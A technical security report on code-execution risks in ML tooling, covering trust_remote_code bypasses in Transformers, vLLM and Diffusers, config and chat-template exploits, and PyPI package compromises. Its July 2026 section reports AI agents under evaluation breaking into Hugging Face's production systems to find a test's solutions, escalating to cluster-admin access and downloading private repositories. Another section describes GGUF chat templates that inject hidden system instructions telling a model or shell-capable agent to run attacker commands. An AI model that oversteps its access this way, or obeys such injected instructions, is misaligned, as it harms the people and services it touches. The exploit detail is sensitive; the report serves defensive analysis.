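Allowing one model's code to run can also affect models loaded later in the same process. *Avoid overwrite existing local implementation when loading remote custom model* (Isotr0py, 2025) describes a bug triggered by loading a text-comparison model from Alibaba with the switch on. Alibaba's code replaced the Transformers library's own class for the Qwen2 architecture. Ordinary Qwen2 models loaded later in that process then used Alibaba's class and gave unexpected results, even with the switch off. This was not an attack, but a hostile publisher could have used the same behaviour to tamper with other models in the process. The Transformers project merged a fix in June 2025.

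Operators can build a rough allowlist by writing a small loading function that looks up each approved model's commit hash and turns the switch on only for those models. For every other model, the function relies on the library not to run the model's code when the switch is off.

### Three flaws in vLLM

Between December 2025 and March 2026, three public advisories described ways that Python code shipped with a model could run on a vLLM server even though the operator had disallowed it.

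| Flaw | Published | Code that ignored the refusal | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | December 2025 | Configuration class for one model family | Before 0.11.1 | Removed the class |
| CVE-2026-22807 | January 2026 | Model registry | 0.10.1 up to 0.13.0 | Added a check to the registry's import helper |
| CVE-2026-27893 | March 2026 | Two model files | 0.10.1 up to 0.17.1 | Replaced a fixed "yes" with the operator's setting |

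CVE-2025-66448 was in a class that vLLM used to read the configuration of Llama Nemotron Nano VL, an NVIDIA model that processes images and text. The model's image component has its own configuration, nested inside the main one, with its own `auto_map` entry. vLLM's class passed that entry to the import function and created an instance of the class it returned, without checking the operator's setting.

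According to Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config*, which reproduces the project's advisory, an attacker needed two repositories. One looked harmless, but its configuration pointed to the other, which contained the hostile code. Someone inspecting the first would have found only a name in a JSON file. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448*, in the US government's vulnerability database, lists vLLM 0.11.1 as the first safe version.

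Miggo's *CVE-2025-66448* explains that the maintainers fixed the flaw by deleting the class and the file that contained it. This stopped the reported attack but removed only one of the places in vLLM that called the import function without a check.

vLLM's model registry, which matches a model to the code that will run it, was another. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) reports that the registry imported every class named in the `auto_map` entries of a model's configuration, whatever the operator had chosen. This flaw, CVE-2026-22807, was broader than the one in the configuration class because it did not depend on a particular NVIDIA model. The code ran while the server was starting, so an attacker who could influence which repository or local directory the server loaded did not need to be able to send it requests.

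This time the maintainers repaired the import step. The registry calls the import function through a small helper, and Miggo's *CVE-2026-22807* describes how the patch made the helper take the operator's setting and check it. In the source code, the check now comes immediately before the import. The setting has no default value in vLLM's helper, so Python raises an error if a developer calls the helper without it. The helper deliberately catches errors instead of raising them, which could confuse operators because a refusal appears in the log as a warning that vLLM was unable to load the class, with the reason in the attached error details.

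This repair did not prevent CVE-2026-27893 because the vulnerable code did not use the helper. Two of vLLM's model files, for Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, called loading functions in Transformers with `trust_remote_code=True` hardcoded. The Nemotron file did this to build the part of the model that handles images, and the Kimi file did it to load the component that prepares images for the model. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) confirms that the affected code included both earlier fixes. A malicious publisher could reach the vulnerable code by naming one of these two architectures in a repository's configuration file.

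The two earlier fixes dealt with imports that lacked a check. The Nemotron and Kimi files ran the check, but a line in each hardcoded the answer to "yes", so a developer searching for unchecked imports would have missed both.

Kimi K2.5's own instructions require remote code, so the developer who added these lines probably turned the switch on to make the model load. The fixed value changed nothing for people who ran the model as recommended, because they had already allowed remote code. Ordinary tests with the switch on would also have passed. Only operators who had refused remote code were worse off, and catching that would have required a test that loaded a model needing remote code with the switch off and expected an error.

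The advisory's fix was to use the operator's setting in both files and raise a clear error if a component needed code that the operator had not approved. The flaw also affected products built on vLLM, including versions of Red Hat's AI Inference Server, Enterprise Linux AI and OpenShift AI listed in NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*. A later vulnerability report from Red Hat (2026) describes the same two lines as an incomplete fix for the configuration-class and registry flaws.

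### A configuration field that loaded outside code

The flaws in vLLM all involved the ordinary route for remote code. Transformers had a second route that bypassed `trust_remote_code`. Pluto Security found it and explains how it worked in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*.

In March 2025, Transformers gained support for downloadable kernels, which are fast GPU routines for particular calculations such as attention. Publishers distribute kernels as Python packages in Hugging Face repositories, and a separate package named `kernels` downloads and imports them.

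The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, came from combining kernel loading with the way Transformers has long read `config.json`. The library sets a few known fields and then copies all the others onto the configuration object. These included `_attn_implementation_internal`, a field meant only for internal use, which selects the attention routine. From version 4.56.0, if the field's value looked like a repository name, Transformers treated it as a kernel and had the `kernels` package import it. A model's configuration could therefore make the library run code from any repository on the site. The user saw no warning, and the model could still load normally.

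The developers had seen part of the danger. When Transformers read a configuration, it replaced the public version of the field with the user's own choice. When it saved a configuration, it removed the internal version. It did not remove the internal version when reading, the only case where an attacker controls the file.

An attack worked only if the victim had a vulnerable version of Transformers, had installed the optional `kernels` package, and loaded the attacker's model. Pluto Security gives the vulnerable range as 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, while OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto's range is probably more accurate, since Pluto traces the flaw to a specific change in August 2025. In either case, the advice to users is to install 5.3.0 or later.

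Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions of Transformers over the 187 days between the release of 4.56.0 and the fix. This number greatly overstates the exposure, because most of those installations probably lacked the `kernels` package, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Even if every `kernels` download went onto a machine with a vulnerable version, that would be less than 1% of the 232 million.

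Pluto argues that the requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, since machines with GPUs are the most likely to have the package and also hold the most valuable credentials. That is plausible, although 1.7 million downloads is small if every setup for running models on GPUs includes the package, as Pluto also claims. Neither count measures machines, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly, while one download can end up in a system image that runs on hundreds of servers. Only people who loaded a malicious configuration were attacked.

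The fix in Transformers 5.3.0 has two parts. First, the library no longer copies `_attn_implementation_internal` or one similar internal field from a downloaded configuration. This is a denylist, and Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist. Second, loading a kernel now requires `trust_remote_code` unless the kernel comes from `kernels-community`, Hugging Face's official kernel organisation. This check would still work if an attacker found another way to supply a kernel's name. It amounts to an allowlist of one publisher, with no requirement to pin a version.

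Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto's report. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine kernel changes, and the public vulnerability record appeared 81 days after the release. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads. Some users had probably pinned an old version for stability and had no particular reason to change it.

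### Diffusers and the check-to-use gap

Diffusers, with about 7 million downloads a month, has its own version of `trust_remote_code`. It builds an image generator as a "pipeline" of several models and supporting components, and a repository can include Python code for the pipeline or for individual components. Until version 0.38.0, Diffusers loaded a pipeline in two stages:

1. The function `download` fetched the configuration, checked whether it called for custom code, and stopped if the user had not consented. Otherwise it downloaded the rest of the repository.
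2. The function `from_pretrained`, which had called `download`, read the configuration again from disk, worked out which Python file to use, and imported it.

Only the first stage contained the check, so any difference between what `download` examined and what `from_pretrained` later imported could let unapproved code through. Researchers found five such differences, recorded under three CVE numbers.

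One flaw came from how the two stages handled a missing custom pipeline. If the user had not asked for one, Diffusers recorded this as `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The check in the first stage correctly treated `None` as no custom pipeline, but the second stage inserted the value into a file name and looked for `None.py`. If the repository contained that file, Diffusers imported it. Zaban and Shani, who reported the flaw as CVE-2026-44827, note that the repository's configuration could be entirely ordinary, so the unusual file name was the only visible sign.

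The two stages could also use different commits, because `download` requested the configuration and the remaining files separately. Unless the user had pinned a revision, each request fetched the newest commit at that moment. A publisher who changed the configuration between the two requests could pass the check with a harmless file and have the second stage act on a hostile one. The attack, CVE-2026-45804, worked only if the files were not already in the local cache.

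An attacker could not realistically time this for one chosen victim, but a popular model has many first downloads. Suppose 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, spread evenly over the day. That is 0.116 downloads per second, so on average 0.035 of them are inside a 0.3-second gap at any moment. A publisher who switched the configuration and then switched it back would catch one person in about 29 attempts. Each attempt also risks discovery, because anybody who started a download while the altered configuration was online would get the usual error about custom code, and someone might notice the brief change. The expected yield from a single model is therefore low, though an attacker in control of a very popular one could keep trying. Pinning a commit removes the gap, because both requests then fetch the same files.

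The other three differences were in which files the check covered. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) groups them as CVE-2026-44513:

- A user could load a model from one repository with a pipeline from another. The check looked for the pipeline's code in the model's repository, did not find it there, and approved the load.
- If the model was in a local directory, Diffusers skipped `download` and with it the check, even when the pipeline came from a repository on Hugging Face.
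- Custom components inside a local directory also ran without a check.

The local cases matter for organisations that copy models to internal storage before using them. They may do this partly for security, but when Diffusers loaded a local copy, it skipped the check it would have applied to the original.

Version 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, moved the check from `download` to the function that every custom Python file passes through before it is imported, which the advisory calls the chokepoint. If the user has not consented, loading now fails with an error, regardless of how the file's name reached that function, which repository the file came from, or when the configuration changed. The same change closed the `None.py` route and the timing gap, neither of which needed special handling in the new check. Users who could not upgrade had to inspect local copies for unexpected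 Python files and read any outside pipeline code themselves.

### Putting the check where the import happens

These cases support putting the check at the single point where the program imports code. An earlier check depends on predicting what the import will do, and the prediction can be wrong in ways that are hard to list. In Diffusers, it was wrong in five ways. The equivalent mistake in vLLM was leaving the check to each caller of the import function, and two callers omitted it.

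The rule is easier to follow if the import function refuses by default. Sentence Transformers, a library for comparing texts that builds on Transformers, has a function that imports a class from a model's repository. That function has its own `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default. The import function in Transformers has no such setting, so it imports the code even if the developer calling it forgets about security.

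A program may also import Python code in more places than its developers remember. Transformers had one such import for custom model classes, and then the `kernels` package added another. CVE-2026-4372 could appear without a mistake in the existing check because a new feature loaded Python code by a different route. The rule therefore calls for searching the whole program, including its optional packages, whenever a new feature downloads anything.

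This rule alone would not have prevented CVE-2026-27893. Even if Transformers had checked for consent inside the import function, the Nemotron and Kimi files would still have passed `True`, and the check would have approved the import. Because calling code can supply the answer to such a check, the decision also has to come from the operator, in a way that intermediate code cannot change.

PyTorch's `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` variable gives operators this kind of control over pickle files. A similar setting to disable remote code for the whole process, read directly by the import function, would have blocked both hard-coded lines in vLLM. It would be inconvenient when only one model in a process needs remote code, since the setting would have to apply to all of them.

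An operator's allowlist of repositories at pinned revisions would handle that situation better. If the import function checked the list, a hard-coded `True` would not let it load code from an unlisted repository. The list would also have stopped the two-repository attack on vLLM, unless the operator had approved the repository with the hostile code. It would not stop an import that did not check it, so the kernel loader would have needed the same change.

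Scanning source code for the switch is a weaker substitute. Pluto Security observes that some organisations scan their code for `trust_remote_code=True`. A scan of only the operator's own code would have missed the flaws that bypassed a refusal, because they worked with the switch off. A scan that also covered installed packages could have found the two lines in vLLM's model files, but not the other bypasses, where the relevant code lacked the check or applied it to the wrong thing.

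### A fake model whose users ran the script themselves

All of these checks assume that the user loads the model through a library. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a campaign that avoided this step. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. It had a similar name and copied the original description almost word for word, but told users to download the repository and run a script, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS.

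`loader.py` first printed fake training output to look like a real loading program. It then fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords and session cookies, Discord credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and other sensitive files. The hidden step failed on Linux and macOS, and the script suppressed the error. Because the command was on an outside website, the attacker could change it without touching the repository, and anyone who examined the repository saw only the script that fetched it.

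`trust_remote_code` had no role in this. It is a setting of functions in Transformers, Diffusers and vLLM, and the victims did not need to call any of them. They ran the attacker's file with Python themselves, which is the same as running any downloaded program. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting and the safetensors format would not have helped, because the script did not need to touch the weights. A check in the import function would not have helped either, because no library was importing the file on the user's behalf.

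The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending models list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked machine-generated. Because the attackers probably faked the download count, it is poor evidence of how many people a hidden flaw such as CVE-2026-4372 could reach, although Pluto Security cites it for that purpose. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people ran the script. There is better evidence that the attackers could push a fake model to the top of a list that people use to find new ones.

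HiddenLayer found six more repositories from the campaign under another account, uploaded on 24 April, with names borrowed from well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. They contained nearly the same script and fetched their commands from the same address. Several had names ending in GGUF, a format that, like safetensors, does not use pickle. Those names could have reassured users who had learned to prefer such formats.

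Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised people who had run any of the fake filter's files on Windows to wipe the computer and to use a different computer to change every password that had been stored on it.

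## Configuration fields, templates and datasets that turn into code

A model repository can make the machine that loads it run code even if the repository contains no Python files. Its configuration holds only text and numbers, but a library may use one of those values to choose a class, evaluate an expression or open a file.

Remote code arrives as Python files, which a user can read beforehand and refuse through `trust_remote_code`. A configuration field usually selects a function already on the machine, from Python or an installed package, and supplies its arguments. A check that runs before shipped files are imported doesn't catch this, because no shipped file is imported. A Keras flaw of this kind let a model's configuration name any Python function as a layer.

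### Metadata that names a class

Putting class names in configuration files lets a researcher compare two training methods by changing one line of settings instead of editing the program. Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains, supports this with a field named `_target_`. Hydra's `instantiate` function imports whatever the field names and calls it with the neighbouring values as arguments. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the same field in its NeMo AutoModel training tool can name a class, a function or an object in a local Python file. The person who writes such a file normally also runs the program, and so could run any code anyway.

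That is no longer true when the settings come with a model from a stranger. Unit 42, the threat-research group at Palo Alto Networks, found three libraries that passed settings from a downloaded model to `instantiate`: NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building AI models; Uni2TS, a Salesforce library for forecasting time series; and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Unit 42 notified the developers in April 2025 and published the findings in January 2026.

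| Library | Format of the weights | Where the class name came from | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | PyTorch or safetensors, inside an archive | A settings file in the same archive | Version 2.3.2 checks each name and the object it leads to |
| Uni2TS | Safetensors | `config.json` | Allowlist of modules (July 2025) |
| FlexTok | Safetensors | `config.json`, or the descriptive text in the safetensors file | Allowlist of classes (June 2025) |

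`instantiate` accepts any callable, although the developers expected the metadata to name one of their own classes, with a few simple arguments. An attacker can instead name the built-in Python function that runs a string as code and put the string in the next field.

Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files, and the format worked as intended in both. FlexTok took metadata from the safetensors loader, decoded it with a Python function that accepts only plain values and cannot run code, and passed the result to Hydra. Uni2TS used Hugging Face's library for custom model classes, which lets developers register a function that converts a particular setting before the class receives it. The function Uni2TS registered called Hydra's `instantiate`.

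NeMo's flaw had existed since 2020 or earlier. PyTorch's allowlist restricted the pickle files inside NeMo archives, but the metadata never went through PyTorch's loader. By January 2026, more than 700 models on Hugging Face used the NeMo format, including some of the most popular on the site.

As of December 2025, Unit 42 knew of no attacks that used these flaws, but it found that the pattern could be common. In October 2025, it saw models on Hugging Face using more than 100 Python libraries, almost 50 of which relied on Hydra in some way. Many of these may be harmless, since the danger arises only if a library takes the settings from the model.

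### Forbidden names and permitted classes

Hydra's maintainers added a warning to the documentation and wrote code that compares a target's name with a denylist of dangerous functions before importing it, and refuses exact matches. As of January 2026, no Hydra release included this code.

As with ModelScan's list, an attacker can get around this one by reaching a forbidden function through any module that holds a reference to it. Unit 42 did so through a module in Python's standard library. Hydra's documentation warns users not to rely on the list alone.

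NeMo checks every `_target_` in the settings, including those nested inside the arguments of another, against an allowlist. Each name must begin with an approved package such as NeMo or PyTorch. This check is not enough alone because some NeMo modules import Python's `os` module, so a name that begins with NeMo's own package can still lead to a function that runs shell commands. NeMo therefore also imports the target and checks whether it is a subclass of an expected class and whether it comes from an approved module. The shell function fails this check because Python records the system module that defines it, regardless of the path used to reach it. Checking the name first also keeps NeMo from importing unapproved packages, whose top-level code would run on import.

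An allowlist is less disruptive here than for pickle files. A library's developers know which of their own classes a model's settings can name, whereas a pickle file may hold nearly any object that a researcher attached during training. Users who write classes outside the approved packages still lose some convenience.

The check on class names protects only the metadata. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (July 2026) described another flaw in NeMo, in the code that parses checkpoints, that could let a malicious file run code.

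### Chat templates and their evaluator

A chat template is a Jinja program that turns a conversation into the text a model reads. It has to be a program because the layout of that text can depend on the conversation, for example on whether there is a system message. Publishers usually put the template in the tokenizer's settings or in its own file. A GGUF file contains it as metadata, next to the weights.

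Jinja was made for web pages whose developers write their own templates. It lets a template read the attributes of the values it receives and call their methods. Python objects have internal attributes that lead to their classes and from there to the rest of the interpreter, including functions that run commands. A template in ordinary Jinja can therefore do anything the server can do.

For untrusted templates, Jinja offers a restricted evaluator called the sandboxed environment, which refuses access to the internal attributes. *fix(core): correct misleading jinja2 sandboxing comment*, a change to LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, explains that ordinary attributes and method calls still work. If a developer passes the template an object with a method that deletes files, the template can call that method. Developers sometimes expect the sandbox to block more,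 and the LangChain code comment had said that it blocked all attribute access.

In 2024, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a package for running GGUF models from Python, rendered the templates in model files with ordinary Jinja. A malicious GGUF file could therefore run code on the user's machine, even though the format has no pickle and the file contained no Python source. The developers fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-34359) by switching to Jinja's sandboxed environment. Transformers uses a version of that environment that also prevents templates from changing the data they receive. The same mistake later appeared in SGLang, a model server that rendered templates from GGUF files without a sandbox (CVE-2026-5760), according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*.

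The sandbox has had security holes. Python's string-formatting method can look up attributes named in its pattern, so the sandbox substitutes a checked version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* and *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026) describe two ways for a template to reach the unchecked version and run arbitrary Python code. Jinja 3.1.6 fixed the one that used a template filter for looking up attributes. Operators who rely on the sandbox therefore need to keep Jinja up to date.

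Programs such as llama.cpp avoid this problem by rendering templates in C++, with no Python interpreter behind the evaluator for a template to reach.

### Templates that put words in the model's mouth

A template can do harm without leaving its sandbox, because it writes the text that the model reads. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models, all in GGUF format, from two publishers. Together they had 2,428 downloads, though one person may account for several.

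One of the publishers, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last weights in each file. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of the file that the header lists, so it ignored the extra bytes. Mir2k later rewrote both models' templates to add a system message, invisible in the chat window, that told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who copied and ran that line would unpack and start the hidden program.

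When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the templates from the other publisher, timdedid, inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. If the model is an agent with shell access, it can do this without the user having to copy anything.

These templates only inserted text, as every chat template does, so even a flawless sandbox would have rendered them. The sandbox protects the server from the template, but not the user or the agent's tools from what the model writes after reading the template's output.

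The scan's five models in 3.27 million are about one in 650,000, but it counted only models still online that day, and other counts are higher. *Canary*, an audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 templates it classes as malicious. The two projects may also have used different criteria, since a template that adds instructions is not always hostile.

People can check templates far more easily than weights. Pillar Security, which studied such backdoors on 18 models and four programs for running them, notes that anyone who reads a template can see the added conditions. Most templates are copies. Of more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, only about 2,600 had a distinct template, according to Pillar. An operator can therefore compare a template with the one from the model's original publisher and read only the differences. Pinning a commit also helps. Anyone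 who had pinned a Mir2k model before 26 November would have kept the old template, although the hidden program would still have been on the disk.

The safetensors loader rejects files with bytes that belong to no tensor, so the hidden program could not have been stored in a safetensors file. The template could still have been distributed alongside one, because safetensors repositories also contain a template.

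### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, a group of AI agents used dataset files and settings to break into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents were running on OpenAI models under evaluation and were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity test.

Hugging Face lets visitors browse the rows of a dataset on its website. To prepare these rows, worker processes open the uploaded files, following each dataset's own configuration. The agents uploaded datasets that made the workers do two things the workers' designers had not intended.

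Hugging Face published two accounts, which differ on how the agents got in. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, described two ways of running code, one of them a "remote-code dataset loader". The fuller account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), replaced that description. According to its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, the first technique only read files, and only the second ran code. The correction matters for defence because a setting that disables remote code would have stopped a loading script but does not stop a worker from opening a data file.

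The first technique used HDF5, a file format for large scientific arrays. An HDF5 file can leave its numbers in a separate file and record only that file's location, a feature called external raw storage. The agents uploaded valid HDF5 files that pointed to files on the worker's own file system, including the special file through which Linux exposes a process's environment variables. The worker read these files as array data, and Hugging Face's public interface returned their contents as rows of the dataset, giving the agents the worker's secrets and source code.

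The second technique used fsspec, a Python library for opening files in many kinds of storage through one interface. One of its formats, the reference file, lists pieces of data by location, starting position and length, and allows Jinja expressions so that a short description can stand for many similar pieces. Callahan (2026), in *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem*, reports that the agents put a multiplication where the starting position belonged and the worker computed it, which showed that it evaluated expressions from a stranger's dataset. The worker used ordinary Jinja, without the sandbox that Transformers uses for chat templates, and the agents went on to run their own Python code.

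A sandboxed evaluator would probably have stopped them, unless it had a vulnerability like those in the OSV records. Refusing templates altogether would have been stricter. A starting position is a number, so a loader for untrusted files can require a number in that field.

OpenAI's technical report describes the same two steps and says that the file-reading technique ran no operating-system commands. The two companies drew partly on different records, so their agreement is good evidence for the sequence, although both were involved in the incident.

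### Why the URL allowlist did not help

The workers used Hugging Face's `datasets` library, which accepts web addresses on Hugging Face and raises an error for any other. Without such an allowlist, a stranger could use the server to request pages from inside its own network. According to Elastic, a search and security company, the agents tried this first. They tried to reach the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a machine can get temporary credentials, and the allowlist blocked them.

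The allowlist restricted where the library could fetch files from, but not what those files could make the worker do afterwards. Both later techniques used malicious files on Hugging Face, which the library was allowed to fetch. An HDF5 file contained the location of the secret file, and the HDF5 library opened the secret file as an ordinary local file. The worker evaluated the template in its own memory.

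Another weakness of a list of approved addresses is that an approved site may accept uploads from anyone. The agents' control program on the workers fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The library's check did not apply because the program made these requests itself, and a firewall that permitted connections only to Hugging Face would also have allowed them.

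### How one worker led to several clusters

The damage grew mainly through credentials. Hugging Face ran the workers in pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. Kubernetes manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. The table shows how the agents moved outward from the worker, and draws on Callahan and on noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

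| What the agents found | What it gave them | What Hugging Face changed |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets in the worker's environment variables | Tokens and a fixed password for an internal database | Rotated the credentials |
| The cloud metadata service, which code in a pod could reach | The identity of the machine under the pod | Blocked pods from reaching the service |
| No rule against creating privileged pods | Full control of the machine | Set stricter rules for new pods |
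| A credential for a connector that several clusters shared | Administrator rights in those clusters | Gave each cluster its own credential |
| A key for the company's private network | Access to internal systems | Rotated the key |

The shared connector caused the most harm. A setup mistake had put it in a Kubernetes group with unlimited rights, so one stolen credential gave access to several clusters. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 workers. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator or machine-level access in more than one cluster.

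Narrower credentials gave better protection. OpenAI reports that one agent took the temporary credentials of a worker's machine and tried to list the rest of the cluster and read its secrets. Kubernetes denied the requests because the credentials covered only that machine and its pods.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets connected with the test they were trying to solve. The agents also read records of search queries to the dataset server. The company found no tampering with public models, datasets or published packages. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

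### What closed the two routes

Hugging Face closed both routes in its dataset-processing software and rebuilt the affected cluster. The HDF5 fix changed how that software treats external references, not the HDF5 library itself, as Heber (2026), executive director of The HDF Group, which maintains the format, pointed out on 31 July. Some later accounts still described the flaw as an HDF5 vulnerability. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* rejects that label and notes that external storage has been a documented feature since 1998. The library opens files with the permissions of the program that uses it, and here that program was a service with access to secrets. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

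The HDF Group is right that updating the library would not have removed the danger, but its statement that no memory error occurred applies only to the external-storage technique. OpenAI's report mentions a different HDF5 technique that made a worker return a small part of its own memory.

File locations in metadata can cause similar problems without HDF5. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes a flaw in the `datasets` library through version 5.0.0. When building a dataset from a folder, the library read each file's name from a metadata field without checking that it pointed inside the folder, so a crafted name could make the library open a file elsewhere on the machine.

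For services that accept HDF5 files from strangers, The HDF Group recommends rejecting external storage unless the service needs it, and listing a file's outside references without opening them. If the service needs such references, it should restrict them to approved directories. The same rules should cover links to other HDF5 files, arrays assembled from several files, and plugins that the library loads as compiled code. The group also recommends keeping credentials away from the workers that read the files, which limits the damage if a reference gets past the other checks.

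Each service still sets these rules itself. The HDF Group plans a profile for untrusted files that would deny outside access by default. Its *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asks maintainers which of these features their workflows need, so that the new defaults do not break legitimate uses.

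## Python packages, imports and startup files

The libraries that check model files and datasets are themselves Python packages, so anyone who can publish a new version of one can run code on the machines that install it, whichever models those machines load.

### Why importing a package runs its code

Suppose a training script contains the line `import lightning`. Python then does the following:

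1. It checks whether the process has already loaded a module with that name. If so, it reuses the module and stops.
2. It goes through the directories on its search path in order and takes the first match. Installed packages are usually in a directory called site-packages.
3. It reads the file it found and compiles it to bytecode, the compact form that the interpreter executes. For a package, this file is `__init__.py`.
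4. It executes the file from top to bottom.

Python cannot skip step 4, because a Python file has no separate table of definitions. A function exists only after Python has executed the statement that defines it. Python also executes every other statement at the top level of the file, including any that starts a program. Packages import one another, so a single import line can run hundreds of files that the operator does not know about. Python's release notes for version 3.15 attribute the slow start of many large programs to this work. In that version, programmers can mark an import as lazy, which postpones running the module's code until the program first uses the module.

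Installing a package often runs none of its code. Most packages come as wheels, which are archives that pip, Python's standard installer, only has to unpack. Packages that come as source code can run a build script during installation.

### One line in a .pth file

A package can also run code in programs that never import it, through import lines in a .pth file. Python passes each of these lines to `exec()`, which runs a string as code. Warsaw (2026) points out in *PEP 829*, a proposal to change this mechanism, that a line can hold several statements separated by semicolons, so a package author can put almost anything after the first. Packages use the feature to register plug-ins or adapt to their environment, according to Bite Code's newsletter *What's up Python?*

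Python also reads .pth files from a package directory in the user's home folder, and after `sitecustomize` it tries to import `usercustomize`. A program that can write to the home folder can therefore leave code for that user's later Python processes to run. The `-s` option disables this directory, as does a virtual environment (a separate set of packages for one project) unless its settings include the system's packages.

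### LiteLLM: from import to startup in 13 minutes

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two credential-stealing versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which pip downloads packages by default.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the theft to their build system, which ran the security scanner Trivy without pinning its version. A compromised copy of Trivy could read the build's environment variables, which included long-lived passwords for publishing on PyPI. The attackers used those passwords to upload directly to PyPI and did not need to change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub.

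Integrity360 (2026), a security company, gives these times for the attack, all in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers publish version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They publish version 1.82.8, which adds a .pth file |
| 11:48 | Researchers at the company FutureSearch discover the malware |
| 12:44 | The attackers flood the public report on GitHub with bot comments and use maintainers' accounts to close it |

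LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that version 1.82.7 contained malware in `proxy_server.py`, part of the gateway, so the malware ran when a program imported that module. Version 1.82.8 kept the infected module and added `litellm_init.pth`, which ran the malware whenever Python started in an environment with the package installed, even for an unrelated script or a pip command. The malware collected SSH keys, database passwords, and cloud and Kubernetes credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

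The wider reach also caused an endless loop. The malware started child processes, and each new Python process read the .pth file and ran the malware again. According to Trend Micro (2026), the loop crashed the host machines, which led to the malware's discovery.

LiteLLM's maintainers say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI's administrators block a project's downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because its own staff carried out the quarantine, and because 40 minutes from 10:39 would end at 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch noticed anything. The maintainers also asked anyone who had installed LiteLLM before 16:00 that day to check for the bad versions, which is consistent with a longer exposure.

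PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions in that time. It compared this with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and estimated that 40–50% of installs were unpinned, meaning they fetched the newest version. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly and security scanners download new releases to inspect them.

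### Lightning: a payload in the first lines

On 30 April 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of Lightning, the PyTorch training framework. Version 2.6.2 appeared at 12:45 UTC (Endor Labs, 2026), and 2.6.3 followed 13 minutes later, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026). They were available for about 42 minutes.

*Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* (Costa, 2026) reports that the attacker inserted 19 lines near the top of the package's `__init__.py`. These lines started a background thread that launched a second program, which downloaded a JavaScript runtime and used it to run a large, disguised script. Because the lines came before the framework's own imports, the malware started even if the rest of the import failed. Version 2.6.3 differed mainly in no longer printing progress messages.

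According to Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026), the script took environment variables, secrets from the three largest cloud providers, and tokens for GitHub and for npm, the JavaScript package site. It then used the tokens to spread, republishing the victim's npm packages with a copy of itself inside and adding files to the victim's GitHub repositories. Those files restarted the script when a developer opened the project in the VS Code editor or in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

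Some organisations install packages in a sandbox without network access, in case an installation script is malicious. SafeDep's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised* notes that this gave no protection, because the malware ran only when a program imported the package. By then it was inside a training job, notebook or build and had access to all the secrets there.

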